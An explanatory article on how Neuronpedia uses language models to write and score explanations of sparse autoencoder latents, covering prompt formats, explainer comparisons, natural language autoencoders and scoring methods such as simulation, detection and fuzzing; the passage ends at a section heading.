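# How Neuronpedia Writes and Scores Explanations of Sparse Autoencoder Latents

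## What Neuronpedia explains, and the data behind each explanation

Neuronpedia is a public website and open-source platform for studying the inside of language models. Johnny Lin started it in 2023. It hosts tens of millions of latents, which are small components that researchers extract from a model's internal state. Each latent has its own page, called a dashboard, which shows texts the latent responds to strongly, words it makes more likely, statistics, and often a short explanation of what the latent is about. Language models write most of these explanations. In a typical example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini described latent 25994 at layer 20 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as "references to time and duration in various contexts".

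### Why researchers split a model into latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token in context as a long list of numbers. Researchers who wanted to interpret these representations began with single neurons, the model's computing units, and found that many respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, recounts a well-known example in which a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

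Superposition is the usual explanation for why no single dimension of a model's representation space stands for one concept. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model encoding more features than its representation space has dimensions. Concepts then have to share dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. For one token at one layer it computes

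z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the model's representation, a list of d numbers. The encoder W_enc is a table with m rows and d columns, and b_enc is a list of m offsets. The function f leaves most entries at zero, for instance by replacing every negative number with zero. The result z has m entries, one for each latent. Entry z_i is the activation of latent i, which is how strongly that latent fires on this token. The second line maps z back to ĥ, the SAE's reconstruction of h. The decoder W_dec is a table with d rows and m columns, and b_dec is a list of d offsets. Usually m is much larger than d. For the Llama layer above, d is 4,096 and m is 32,768.

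Written out, the second line is a sum:

ĥ = b_dec + z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + … + z_m w_m

where w_i is column i of W_dec, the decoder direction of latent i. Since most activations are zero, only a few directions enter the sum for any one token. The classic training recipe minimises two quantities together: the error between h and ĥ, and a penalty on the size of the activations, which keeps most of them at zero.

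Neither quantity measures meaning. A trained SAE is a numbered list of directions without names, and someone still has to work out what direction 25994 represents. This work is automated because there is so much of it. Der, Kamath and Thompson, who describe how Anthropic uses SAEs to investigate worrying model behaviour, point out that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations to interpret.

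Some researchers now doubt that interpreting a model requires SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further, with the working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. If they are right, SAEs lose part of their justification, but neurons are unlabeled too, so researchers would still have to explain millions of units.

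### From a direction to a list of words

A dashboard shows both what a latent responds to and how it affects the model's next word. A short calculation gives a first estimate of that effect.

A language model ends by computing a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary; the higher the logit, the likelier the token. It gets these scores by multiplying its last representation by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, multiplies the same matrix by a latent's decoder direction. In the notation above, the result for token t is

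u_t · w_i

where u_t is the row of W_U that belongs to t. The reasoning behind it runs as follows. When latent i fires, the representation contains the piece z_i w_i. Each layer of the model adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so that piece can reach the end unchanged. There it raises the logit of t by z_i times u_t · w_i. Sorting all tokens by u_t · w_i puts the latent's top positive logits at one end of the list and its negative logits at the other.

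The calculation needs no text, so it takes little compute. It measures only the direct effect, ignoring what later layers do with the piece and the rescaling that most models apply just before the last step. It is therefore probably more informative about latents near the end of a model than about those near the beginning.

Sometimes the list of top positive logits is almost an explanation by itself. For one latent on Neuronpedia, eight of the top ten are forms or fragments of the word "dashboard". Neuronpedia explains another latent as "documentation links and related topics". Its top positive logits include "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", while the tokens it lowers most include "official" and "documentation" itself. This latent probably fires where documentation is already the subject and makes chapter titles more likely, but the explanation only covers when it fires. Sometimes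 the list doesn't help. For a latent of Llama 3.3 70B with the explanation "guidance on how to", Neuronpedia lists "Contest", "Gut" and assorted punctuation, all with the same tiny value of 0.07.

### From a game to a library

Neuronpedia covered neurons before it covered SAE latents. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recalls setting it up in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with data and code from OpenAI. It soon became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at texts on which a neuron fired and typed in what the texts had in common. During the test period they wrote over 3,000 explanations, and more than half scored higher than GPT-4's on an automated measure that OpenAI had devised. The total later passed 10,000, with half still scoring higher than GPT-4's. Lin hoped to use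 them to train models that explain neurons accurately.

In early 2024 Lin closed the game and turned to serving people who work on SAEs, with the researcher Joseph Bloom setting the direction. Lin's stated reason was that the game served only one facet of one research question. The change would have been necessary anyway, because Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small alone had about 300,000 latents, thirty times the number of explanations players ever wrote. GPT-3.5-Turbo explained them instead, using a method OpenAI had published for neurons in 2023. Neuronpedia's makers called the results "not currently amazing".

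Lin opened the code on 31 March 2025, together with more than four terabytes of data: 11 models, over 60 million latents and other units, over 50 million explanations and over 3 billion activations. The current size is less clear. In late November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page still offered a search over 50 million "latents/vectors", but the true total must be higher. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) counts over 64 million latents in Gemma Scope 2 alone, Google DeepMind's release for the Gemma 3 models.

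The 2025 figure counts explanations, and one latent can have several, so the number of explained latents may be lower. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, *SAE Features*, automatic explanations are available for "many" latents, not all. In November 2026 the site also returned to neurons, its original focus, adding 8.6 million of them from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

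### How the data reach the dashboard

The language model that writes an explanation, called the explainer, normally receives a small selection of stored evidence. The README in Neuronpedia's code repository describes how this evidence is generated, using the example of an SAE with roughly 32,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

1. The SAE's makers publish it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and register it in SAELens, a software library for SAEs.
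2. A program called SAEDashboard runs a corpus through the model and the SAE and computes the activations, working through the latents in batches of 128. The corpus in the example is a version of the Pile, a large public collection of English text and code. The README's advice is to use the data on which the model itself trained, where possible. The run takes between half an hour and a few hours.
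3. For each latent, the program keeps the excerpts with the highest activations. These are the top-activating examples. It adds the top positive and negative logits and the activation density, which is the share of tokens on which the latent fires.
4. A script converts the files, Neuronpedia's staff upload them to shared storage, and a database imports them. Each latent then has a fixed address made up of model, SAE and index number.

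The explanation comes last and can be produced in several ways. A visitor can press a button on the dashboard and choose an explainer. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) lists GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the choices, and the visitor needs an account with the model's provider that has access to the model. For large numbers of latents, users can run batch-autointerp.py, a script that applies OpenAI's method, or Delphi, a library from EleutherAI. Delphi also powers Neuronpedia's autointerp server, a separate program that writes and scores explanations on request. The explanation about time and duration is marked "Triggered by @bot", so it presumably came from a batch run rather than a visitor's request.

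A latent's explanation can also change while the latent stays the same. According to *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, a Neuronpedia blog post from November 2025, the site used a newer prompt to rewrite many explanations for Gemma Scope, the SAEs for Gemma 2. Researchers who cite an explanation may therefore want to note the explainer and the date.

### What the sample can miss

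The README's example uses 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens, or 3,145,728 tokens in total. A latent that fires on 0.01% of tokens will fire about 315 times, enough to fill a dashboard. The "dashboard" latent, which fires on 0.003% of tokens, would be expected to fire 94 times.

Rarer latents give the explainer too little evidence. A latent that fires once in a million tokens will fire about three times in the sample, and an explainer can find a pattern in almost any three texts. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens has about a 73% chance of not firing in the sample at all, if firings are independent. The real chance is higher because firings cluster, since a text about an unusual subject tends to activate the same latent repeatedly.

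The samples also differ from one SAE to the next. Neuronpedia's dashboards for Llama 3.3 70B use 10,000 excerpts of 128 tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. That is 1.28 million tokens, about 40% of the README's figure, and the text is quite different. A latent for a quirk of legal drafting could look empty or misleading in these conversations but clear in the Pile, and the reverse could be true of a latent for how an assistant declines a request. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, Neuronpedia provides top-activating examples from both chat and other text.

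A 128-token excerpt also cannot show whether a latent's activation depends on a passage 500 tokens earlier, even though the SAE with the "dashboard" latent has a listed context size of 1,024 tokens.

A larger corpus would reduce these problems but not the bias from keeping only the strongest examples. A latent may fire most strongly on one narrow kind of text and more weakly on a much broader kind, and an explainer given only the strongest examples will describe the narrow kind. Neuronpedia's makers knew early on that such examples can mislead, so they let visitors enter their own text to see whether a latent fires.

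In Lin's example of such testing, he entered some words that begin with z and found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that seemed to fire on all of them. He then ran 427 such words from a Scrabble list through Neuronpedia's API, and every one activated the latent. This is good evidence that the latent fires on words that begin with z, but it doesn't show whether the latent also fires on other words.

### What people use the explanations for

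Explanations are used most directly in search. When a visitor types "cat", Neuronpedia uses an OpenAI model to turn the word into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that is similar for texts of similar meaning. It then looks for explanations with nearby embeddings, so the results also include explanations that mention "feline" or "tabby". This search compares the query with the explanations, not with the latents themselves, so a latent with a wrong explanation is very hard to find and a latent without one does not appear at all. Two other searches avoid this problem by running the visitor's text through the model and listing the latents that fire, either on the whole text or token by token. Visitors still need explanations to make sense of the list. In Lin's demonstration with a passage on the Magna Carta, the top latent fired on 14 tokens, and its explanation, "historical references", lets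 the reader see that the result is sensible.

Explanations matter more in attribution graphs, diagrams that trace which latents influenced which others as a model produced its next word. Neuronpedia has generated these graphs on request since 2025. Their latents mostly come from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes how a reader hovers over a latent to see its explanation, and counts almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025. A graph holds many latents, and few readers will open the dashboard of each, so they rely on the explanations to work out the model's reasoning. One wrong explanation at an important point can change their conclusions.

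To steer a model, a user picks a latent, usually by its explanation, and Neuronpedia adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's representations while the model generates text. The result depends on how that direction affects the output, but an explanation based on top-activating examples describes the texts that activate the latent. These differ for the documentation latent above, so a user who wanted the model to talk about official documentation might get a table of contents.

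Neuronpedia also publishes exports of its dashboards and explanations, which researchers download in bulk. Meng and colleagues used them to train a model that writes an explanation of a latent from its decoder direction alone. They selected latents that had an explanation, collected up to 12 distinct examples for each, and had a judge model discard pairs in which the explanation didn't fit the examples. They trained on between 12,000 and 48,000 pairs per SAE. In work of this kind, Neuronpedia's explanations are the training targets, so any errors that survive the filter pass into the new model.

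## How the explainer models are prompted

A latent can get very different explanations depending on the evidence the explainer receives and how it is presented. Neuronpedia calls each prompting method an explanation type and shows the type's name under every explanation, next to the explainer's name. The table covers OpenAI's original type and four of Neuronpedia's own.

| Explanation type | What the explainer receives | What it should return |
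|---|---|---|
| oai_token-act-pair | Every token of the top-activating examples, with its activation | One sentence |
| np_token-act-pair-logits | Every token with its activation, and the top positive logits | A concise phrase |
| np_max-act-logits | The strongest token of each example, the token after it, a 24-token snippet around it, and ten top positive logits | A word or short phrase, or "say" and a pattern |
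| np_max-act | The strongest token of each example and a 24-token snippet around it | A word or short phrase |
| np_acts-logits-general | The same evidence as for np_max-act-logits, with fewer instructions | 3 to 20 words |

### Tokens paired with activations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the method behind oai_token-act-pair in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where they used it to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and, for each neuron, kept the five on which it fired most strongly. They then gave GPT-4 a prompt containing an instruction, three solved examples and the new neuron's data from these five excerpts. The instruction told GPT-4 that each neuron looks for some particular thing in a short document, and asked it to summarise that thing in a single sentence without listing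 example words.

Each excerpt takes the form of a column, with one token per line and its activation beside it on a scale from 0 to 10. The code computes the number as

⌊10 · max(a, 0) / a_max⌋

where a is the raw activation, a_max is the highest activation in that neuron's excerpts, and the brackets mean rounding down. One of the solved examples contains part of a film review that begins like this:

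```
esc       0
aping     9
the       4
studio    0
```

The highest activation in this example is 4.24, so the raw value of 4.12 on "aping" becomes 9 and the 1.83 on "the" becomes 4. The example's explanation is "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'". Rounding turns any activation below a tenth of the maximum into 0, so weak firing and no firing look the same in the prompt.

The other two solved examples have the explanations "words related to physical medical conditions" and "phrases related to community". The new neuron's columns follow them, and the prompt ends with the unfinished sentence "this neuron activates for", which the explainer completes in at most 60 tokens by default. The code doesn't edit the answer. The explainer samples its words partly at random, so a second run on the same evidence can produce a different explanation.

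Lin kept OpenAI's default prompts for Neuronpedia and added newer models and longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once. The original code allowed for about 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. The smaller window had room for only two of the neuron's excerpts, and with the larger one the code sometimes had to drop excerpts from the solved examples. Neuronpedia now lists explainer models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI.

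The columns use up a lot of that space. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) point out that the columns take four times as many tokens as the text itself and are hard for a human to follow. The researchers tried four simpler formats. The simplest, Summary, gives the plain excerpt followed by a list of the tokens with the highest activations, and cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. Five of the authors rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the explainer, the average rating rose from 3.49 for OpenAI's format to 4.31 for Summary. With GPT-4, it rose from 4.37 to 4.40, which is within the margin of error.

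Apparently, only a strong explainer can cope with an awkward format. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote Neuronpedia's early explanations from token-activation pairs, so the format may have caused some of the results that Neuronpedia's makers called "not currently amazing." GPT-4 would also have helped, but it was 80 times as expensive in Lee and colleagues' cost estimates.

EleutherAI also dropped the columns. Its explainer reads ordinary running text in which delimiters mark the activating tokens. Neuronpedia offers this method as eleuther_acts_top20.

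### The same latent with different explainers

The same prompt can produce different explanations depending on the explainer model. Neuronpedia's examples for *oai_token-act-pair* include three explanations of latent 3553 from 6-res-jb, an SAE at layer 6 of Google's Gemma-2B. GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations", and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a longer explanation that was also about locations. GPT-4o mini wrote "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations".

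A user searching for trade negotiations could find this latent through one explanation but not the other two. It isn't obvious which explanation is right. The snippet that Neuronpedia prints beside all three comes from a scientific reference, with the journal title *Science of the Total Environment*, and contains neither a place name nor an agreement. Two explainers agree on places, but this is weak evidence because they worked from the same prompt and could have made the same mistake. Some of the disagreement may also come from random sampling.

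When the pattern is plain, the choice of explainer seems to matter less. For latent 5461 of the same SAE, whose snippet mentions small and medium enterprises in China, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave almost the same explanation. But OpenAI found in 2023 that more capable explainers score better on average, which is some reason to prefer GPT-4o's explanation of latent 3553 to GPT-4o mini's.

Token-activation pairs only show which text makes a unit fire, so even a better explainer can't use them to determine what the unit does in the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the explanation would be the same.

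In May 2025 Lin first tried to cover the output side as well. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* adds the top positive logits to OpenAI's prompt, along with a request to be concise and leave out phrases like "phrases related to". Lin attributes the wordiness of earlier explanations to companies training chat models to answer in full sentences. OpenAI's prompt probably contributed too, since two of its three solved examples contain the words "related to".

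Neuronpedia lists 20 explanations that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote with this type, all for latents at layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B. Some are clear, like "Legal citations" and "Although". Five of the 20, including "unclear" and "gibberish/randomness", amount to admitting that the explainer found no clear pattern. Such answers are more useful than invented patterns, but Neuronpedia stores them like any other explanation.

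### A separate list for the next token

In June 2025 Lin dropped the columns and introduced np_max-act-logits. The description of Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* calls it an attempt to replicate the method that Anthropic used for the latents in its attribution graphs. The explainer receives four lists:

1. The maximally activating tokens. For each top-activating example, this is the one token on which the latent fires most strongly.
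2. The tokens that immediately follow them.
3. The ten top positive logits.
4. Snippets of 24 tokens around each maximum.

The explainer has to find a pattern in these lists. If the tokens in the second list have something in common, it should answer "say" followed by the pattern. The prompt gives hints, examples of good short answers, and examples of padding to avoid, and the code cleans up the answer afterwards. OpenAI's o3 once began its answer with "3" and the name of the logits list, probably because the instructions number the lists or the steps. Neuronpedia published the number and the name as part of the explanation.

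Lin demonstrates the method on three latents from Gemma 2 2B's transcoders. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs and supply most latents in attribution graphs. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both the old and new explanations for all three latents, so the difference comes from the prompt or from chance.

The explanation for latent 5943 in layer 21 was "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code" with oai_token-act-pair, and is "cities" with the new type. This is an easy case because the top positive logits Neuronpedia lists are all cities: Nairobi, London, Dublin, Sydney, Toronto, Chicago, Bucharest, Jakarta, Manila and Atlanta.

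The new explanation is neater, but the two could both be true, since the old one describes the text on which the latent fires and the new one describes the words it makes more likely. A reader who hovers over "cities" in an attribution graph can't tell which of these the label describes. "Say cities" would have been clearer, but the explainer uses "say" for patterns in the tokens that follow, and it based this explanation on the logits.

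For latent 14110 in layer 20, the old method gave "bracketed citation numbers within texts". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more capable explainer, did no better with the same method, describing citation numbers and reference identifiers in academic papers. Lin noticed that the token after the one with the highest activation was always "8". The new explanation type gives "say 8" in Lin's account and "say number 8" on Neuronpedia.

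This is the best argument for the second list. OpenAI's columns contain every token of an excerpt, so the 8s were presumably in the old prompt too, but it didn't separate them from the other tokens. Listing them separately was enough for Gemini 2.0 Flash to find what Claude had missed.

It is unclear whether the latent makes the model say 8. Its top positive logits include "itſelf" and "houſe", in the spelling of old printed books, and some names from computer code, but no 8. The only evidence for "say" is that an 8 came next in the stored texts. Later layers may turn the latent's output into a prediction of 8, or the latent may respond to a kind of passage that an 8 tends to follow. One could test this by suppressing the latent and measuring whether the model still predicts the 8.

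For latent 11060 in layer 21, the old explanation was 23 words about *The Six Million Dollar Man* and *The Bionic Woman*, two American television series of the 1970s, and their bionic sound effects. The new one is "sounds". The old explanation was apparently based on one or two striking texts rather than the whole pattern. The top positive logits listed on Neuronpedia suggest a broader pattern, as they include forms of "sound" along with "noises" and "loud".

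The old prompt was not the only reason for the bionic explanation. A visitor later ran the same prompt with GPT-4o mini, which produced "references to sound or auditory experiences", a wordy explanation but one much closer to the new explanation than to the bionic one.

All three latents fire far more often than their new explanations would suggest. Neuronpedia gives latent 14110 an activation density of 4.6%, or about one token in 22, and no ordinary text has that many 8s. Latent 11060 fires on 4.8% of tokens, and people don't write about sounds that much either. The average latent in this transcoder fires on only about 0.07% of tokens, because on average about 11 of the 16,384 latents fire on each token. If the reported densities are right, the explanations fit the strongest activations and leave most of the others unexplained. The new prompt can't help with this, because its text evidence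 also comes only from the top-activating examples.

Lin also concedes that the method may miss subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, because it pushes for short answers and often relies on lists of tokens without their context. He had not yet found an example and asked readers to send one. But such examples would be hard to notice, because a latent that depends on something 60 tokens back would still get a tidy explanation based on the 24 tokens around its maximum activation. A reader would have to study the full excerpts to see that the explanation was wrong.

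Short answers can also disagree more sharply than long ones. For latent 1 of a Gemma 2 2B SAE at layer 0, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". The snippet reads "study population was non-consecutively included", so Gemini probably based its answer on the letters and GPT-4.1 nano on the subject. A reader who saw only one of these answers wouldn't know the other was possible. But for a latent in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku both wrote "consciousness".

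Lin ran np_max-act-logits on the Gemma 2 2B transcoders for layers 16 to 25, the model's last ten layers, where the top positive logits are likely to be most informative. Lin then made the results the default explanations in attribution graphs.

### Less evidence, or fewer instructions

Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* is a simpler version without the logits. Its explainer receives the maximally activating tokens and the 24-token snippets, and must again be brief. Neuronpedia has used it for latents of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, among others, usually with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the explainer. Leaving out the logits loses nothing for a latent like "guidance on how to" in the 70B model, whose logits were a jumble of words and punctuation, but it would remove the best clue for a latent like 5943.

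Typical answers are "office", "many" and "exclamation mark". Three latents at layers 19, 23 and 27 of Llama 3.1 8B all have the explanation "cute". They may do different things at different depths, but a single word for the strongest token won't show any difference between them.

Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* keeps the logits and the list of following tokens but has fewer instructions and examples. It is meant to rely on the explainer model's own intelligence, and Neuronpedia recommends it for models at the level of Gemini 2.0 Flash or better. The explanation should be 3 to 20 words long, describe a pattern instead of listing tokens, and avoid openings such as "words related to". These rules are known because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite once returned them along with its reasoning, and Neuronpedia published that output as the explanation.

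Flash-Lite doesn't always follow its instructions. One of its explanations is just "M", and another is a list of five words that begin with "Shak", including "Shakshuka" and "Shakira". The looser prompt also allows explainers to describe the same latent differently. Neuronpedia shows two explanations of this type for latent 13593 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "Location followed by a dash" and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "cities and associated entities". The first is much more specific, and a handful of texts in which the latent fires on a city without a dash could refute it.

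Sometimes the explanation type hardly matters. For latent 11893 at layer 21, Neuronpedia has one explanation from OpenAI's prompt, "proper nouns that are names of cities, towns, states and schools", one from np_token-act-pair-logits, "proper nouns and location names", and one from np_max-act-logits, "places and organizations". All three have the same subject, and the shorter ones mostly just give less detail.

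### Explaining a latent without any text

In May 2026 Neuronpedia tried giving a model the latent's vector and no example texts. The model came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed NLAs at Anthropic and described them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns a model's internal state into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the state from that text alone.

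Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer has a fixed prompt with a placeholder token. A language model normally converts each token into a list of numbers before its first layer, and at the placeholder the researchers insert the internal state h instead, scaled by a constant. The verbalizer then writes a text z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one where h came from, reads z and outputs an estimate AR(z). The verbalizer's reward in training is

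r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

so it earns more the closer the estimate comes to the original. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the verbalizer's texts.

The reward doesn't require the text to make sense to a human, so the two models could end up using a code that people can't read. To prevent this, the researchers first train the verbalizer to reproduce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each state. During later training, they penalize it for drifting too far from this starting point. The finished NLAs in the paper recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the states, compared with 30 to 40% after training on the summaries alone.

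A natural language autoencoder (NLA) normally describes a model's state at one token of a text. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the NLA's verbalizer an SAE vector instead, without changing anything else. For some latents of Gemma 3 27B, the verbalizer wrote reasonable explanations that matched the top-activating examples. Sometimes they also matched the explanation from an ordinary explainer, and in one case the explanation was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

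It is odd that this works, because the verbalizer learned only from whole states, which in SAE terms are sums of many latents' directions, and never from a single direction. Lin and Chanin write that they "have no idea why this (sometimes) works" and call their test "super unscientific". They don't report how often it fails, and they have asked for someone to run proper experiments and propose a theory.

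They see three possible advantages. The first is that the verbalizer is cheaper to run than a frontier model, though switching to an open model can also save money. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1.

Second, ordinary prompts involve many choices that people make by feel, including the wording, the number of examples and whether to include logits. The verbalizer just receives a vector, but someone still had to choose its fixed prompt, the summaries and the penalty, so many of these decisions have moved from prompting into training. The summaries also affect the format of the explanations. The verbalizers on Neuronpedia tend to write three paragraphs, and only the last is about the token itself, so a user who wants a short explanation has to extract it from the longer text.

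The third advantage is that the verbalizer translates the vector more directly, while an ordinary explainer describes what some texts have in common. This different perspective could help where the stored texts mislead, as they did with the bionic sound effects. Unlike the model of Meng and colleagues, the NLA's verbalizer wasn't trained on Neuronpedia's explanations, so it can't have learned their errors.

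Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs confabulate, usually getting the theme right but the details wrong. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king who isn't in the text. The researchers partly address this by checking whether a claim recurs at neighbouring tokens, since repeated claims are more likely to be true. This check doesn't work for a latent's vector, which has no neighbouring tokens, so a user can only check the explanation against the top-activating examples.

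## How explanations are scored, and what the scores can show

You can test an explanation by giving it to someone who knows nothing else about the latent and asking them to predict when the latent fires. For most scores on Neuronpedia, a language model makes these predictions. Some scoring methods have the model predict a number for every token, while others only have it answer yes or no. This affects how much the scoring costs and which mistakes it can detect.

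### Predicting every activation

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023 together with its method for writing explanations. It has three steps:

1. A language model, the simulator, receives the explanation and some texts, but not the real activations.
2. It predicts an activation for every token.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the score.

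The correlation is

r = Σ (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √( Σ (a_t − ā)² · Σ (p_t − p̄)² )

where a_t is the real activation on token t, p_t is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are (0, 0, 10, 0) and the simulator predicts (0, 5, 5, 0). Both lists average 2.5. The top of the fraction comes to 25 and the bottom to about 43.3, so the score is about 0.58. The simulator found the right token but also marked the one before it. A prediction of (0, 0, 5, 0) would score a perfect 1 despite being half the real size, because correlation ignores scale. Useless predictions score around 0, and the lowest possible score is −1.

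The vast majority of OpenAI's explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of these neurons not very interesting. The low scores were partly due to the limits of GPT-4, which wrote the explanations. Humans wrote better ones, and scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing how the neurons responded to them. But some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short sentence would have scored well for them.

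In its early days as a game, Neuronpedia scored players' explanations with OpenAI's code. According to the scorer's README, each explanation costs about 30 cents to score with GPT-4 as the simulator and 20 texts of 64 tokens. At that price, scoring one explanation for each of the roughly 300,000 latents in Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small would have cost about $90,000.

According to the README, the better explanation also sometimes gets the lower score. One neuron in GPT-2 Small fires on the token "she", but only as part of the word "shelled". GPT-4's explanation, "female pronouns and related phrases", still had the highest score, ahead of a player's explanation that the README describes as far better.

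The choice of texts probably caused this. All 20 were top-activating examples, so nearly every "she" in them would have been part of "shelled", and a simulator that marked "she" as a pronoun would still have picked the right token. A few ordinary texts about women would have exposed the mistake. The README suggests trying ten top texts and ten random ones. Using only top texts also means that the players who outscored GPT-4 were better at predicting activations on the strongest examples, which isn't quite the same as understanding the neurons better.

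### Cheaper tests

Neuronpedia can also run detection, fuzzing and embedding scores through EleutherAI's Delphi library. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue that an explanation should mainly distinguish texts that activate a latent from texts that don't. A latent is inactive on almost all text, so knowing whether it activates provides most of the information about its activations.

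In detection scoring, a model reads the explanation and a few texts and picks out the ones that should activate the latent. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad for this latent, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

In a hypothetical test with five activating texts and five others, the explanation "the word stop" scores 10 out of 10 if all the activating texts contain "stop" and none of the others do. A perfect explanation would get the same score. If three of the other texts also contain "stop", for example because they mention bus stops, the score drops to 7. If two of the activating texts have "won't", the narrow explanation misses both and scores 8 in either case. The broad explanation therefore scores higher than the narrow one when none of the other texts contains "stop", but lower when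 three of them do.

In its own 2024 test, EleutherAI used 50 activating texts, drawn evenly from the weakest to the strongest activations, and 20 random texts that didn't activate the latent. It reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups. With plain accuracy, a model that answered yes to everything would have scored 71%.

Fuzzing tests an explanation on tokens instead of whole texts. The scorer sees activating texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. In the wrongly marked texts, the marks are on random other tokens. For the "stop" latent, a scorer given the explanation "the word stop" would accept a mark on "stop" and reject one on "please", so the explanation would pass easily. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests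 that the explanation has the right token but the wrong context.

Embedding scoring needs only a small model with 400 million parameters, not a large language model. The model turns the explanation and the texts into lists of numbers, and the score depends on whether the activating texts are more similar to the explanation than the others are. The score is usually an AUROC, the probability that a random activating text ranks above a random non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5.

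EleutherAI published these cost estimates in July 2024:

| Task | Prompt tokens per latent | GPT-4o mini, per million latents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an explanation | 963 | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing on five texts | 778 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation on five texts | 24,075 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

EleutherAI estimated a cost of $8,500 for 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The estimate seems to allow for only five test texts per latent, since the Claude prices for one explanation and one five-text test add up to about $8,900 for that many latents. The full detection test has 70 texts, so it would cost 14 times as much as the table shows. That is far more than the cost of writing the explanation, which fits Lin and Chanin's remark in 2026 that scoring costs even more than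 explaining.

Fuzzing, detection and embedding scores take less compute than simulation but aren't interchangeable with it. Paulo and colleagues ranked 600 latents by each score and found correlations with simulation of 0.70 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection and 0.33 for embedding. Smaller scoring models also gave lower scores, so a fuzzing score from one model can't reliably be compared with a detection score from another.

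### Scores from natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Neuronpedia added three scores for checking ordinary explanations without example texts. The scores use an NLA, the pair of models that turns an internal state into text and back.

- nla_reconstructor passes the explanation to the NLA's reconstructor, which turns it into a vector, and measures how closely this points in the same direction as the latent's vector. Lin and Chanin say it works poorly and that the scores were almost always very bad.
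- nla_verbalizer has the NLA's verbalizer describe the latent's vector in words, then compares the embedding of this description with that of the explanation. They rate it as okay.
- nla_verbalizer_last does the same with only the last paragraph of the description. They find it slightly better but call it "extremely hacky", as other NLAs may not leave the token itself for the last paragraph.

These ratings are impressions and aren't based on measurements. Lin and Chanin suspect a conceptual error in the reconstructor score. The score may fail because the reconstructor learned to rebuild whole states from several paragraphs, but here it has to match a single direction from a short phrase.

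The verbalizer scores measure whether two explanations agree, but neither explanation has been compared with the latent's activations. NLAs often get details wrong, so a correct explanation could score badly because the verbalizer made a mistake.

### Whether Neuronpedia scores explanations by default

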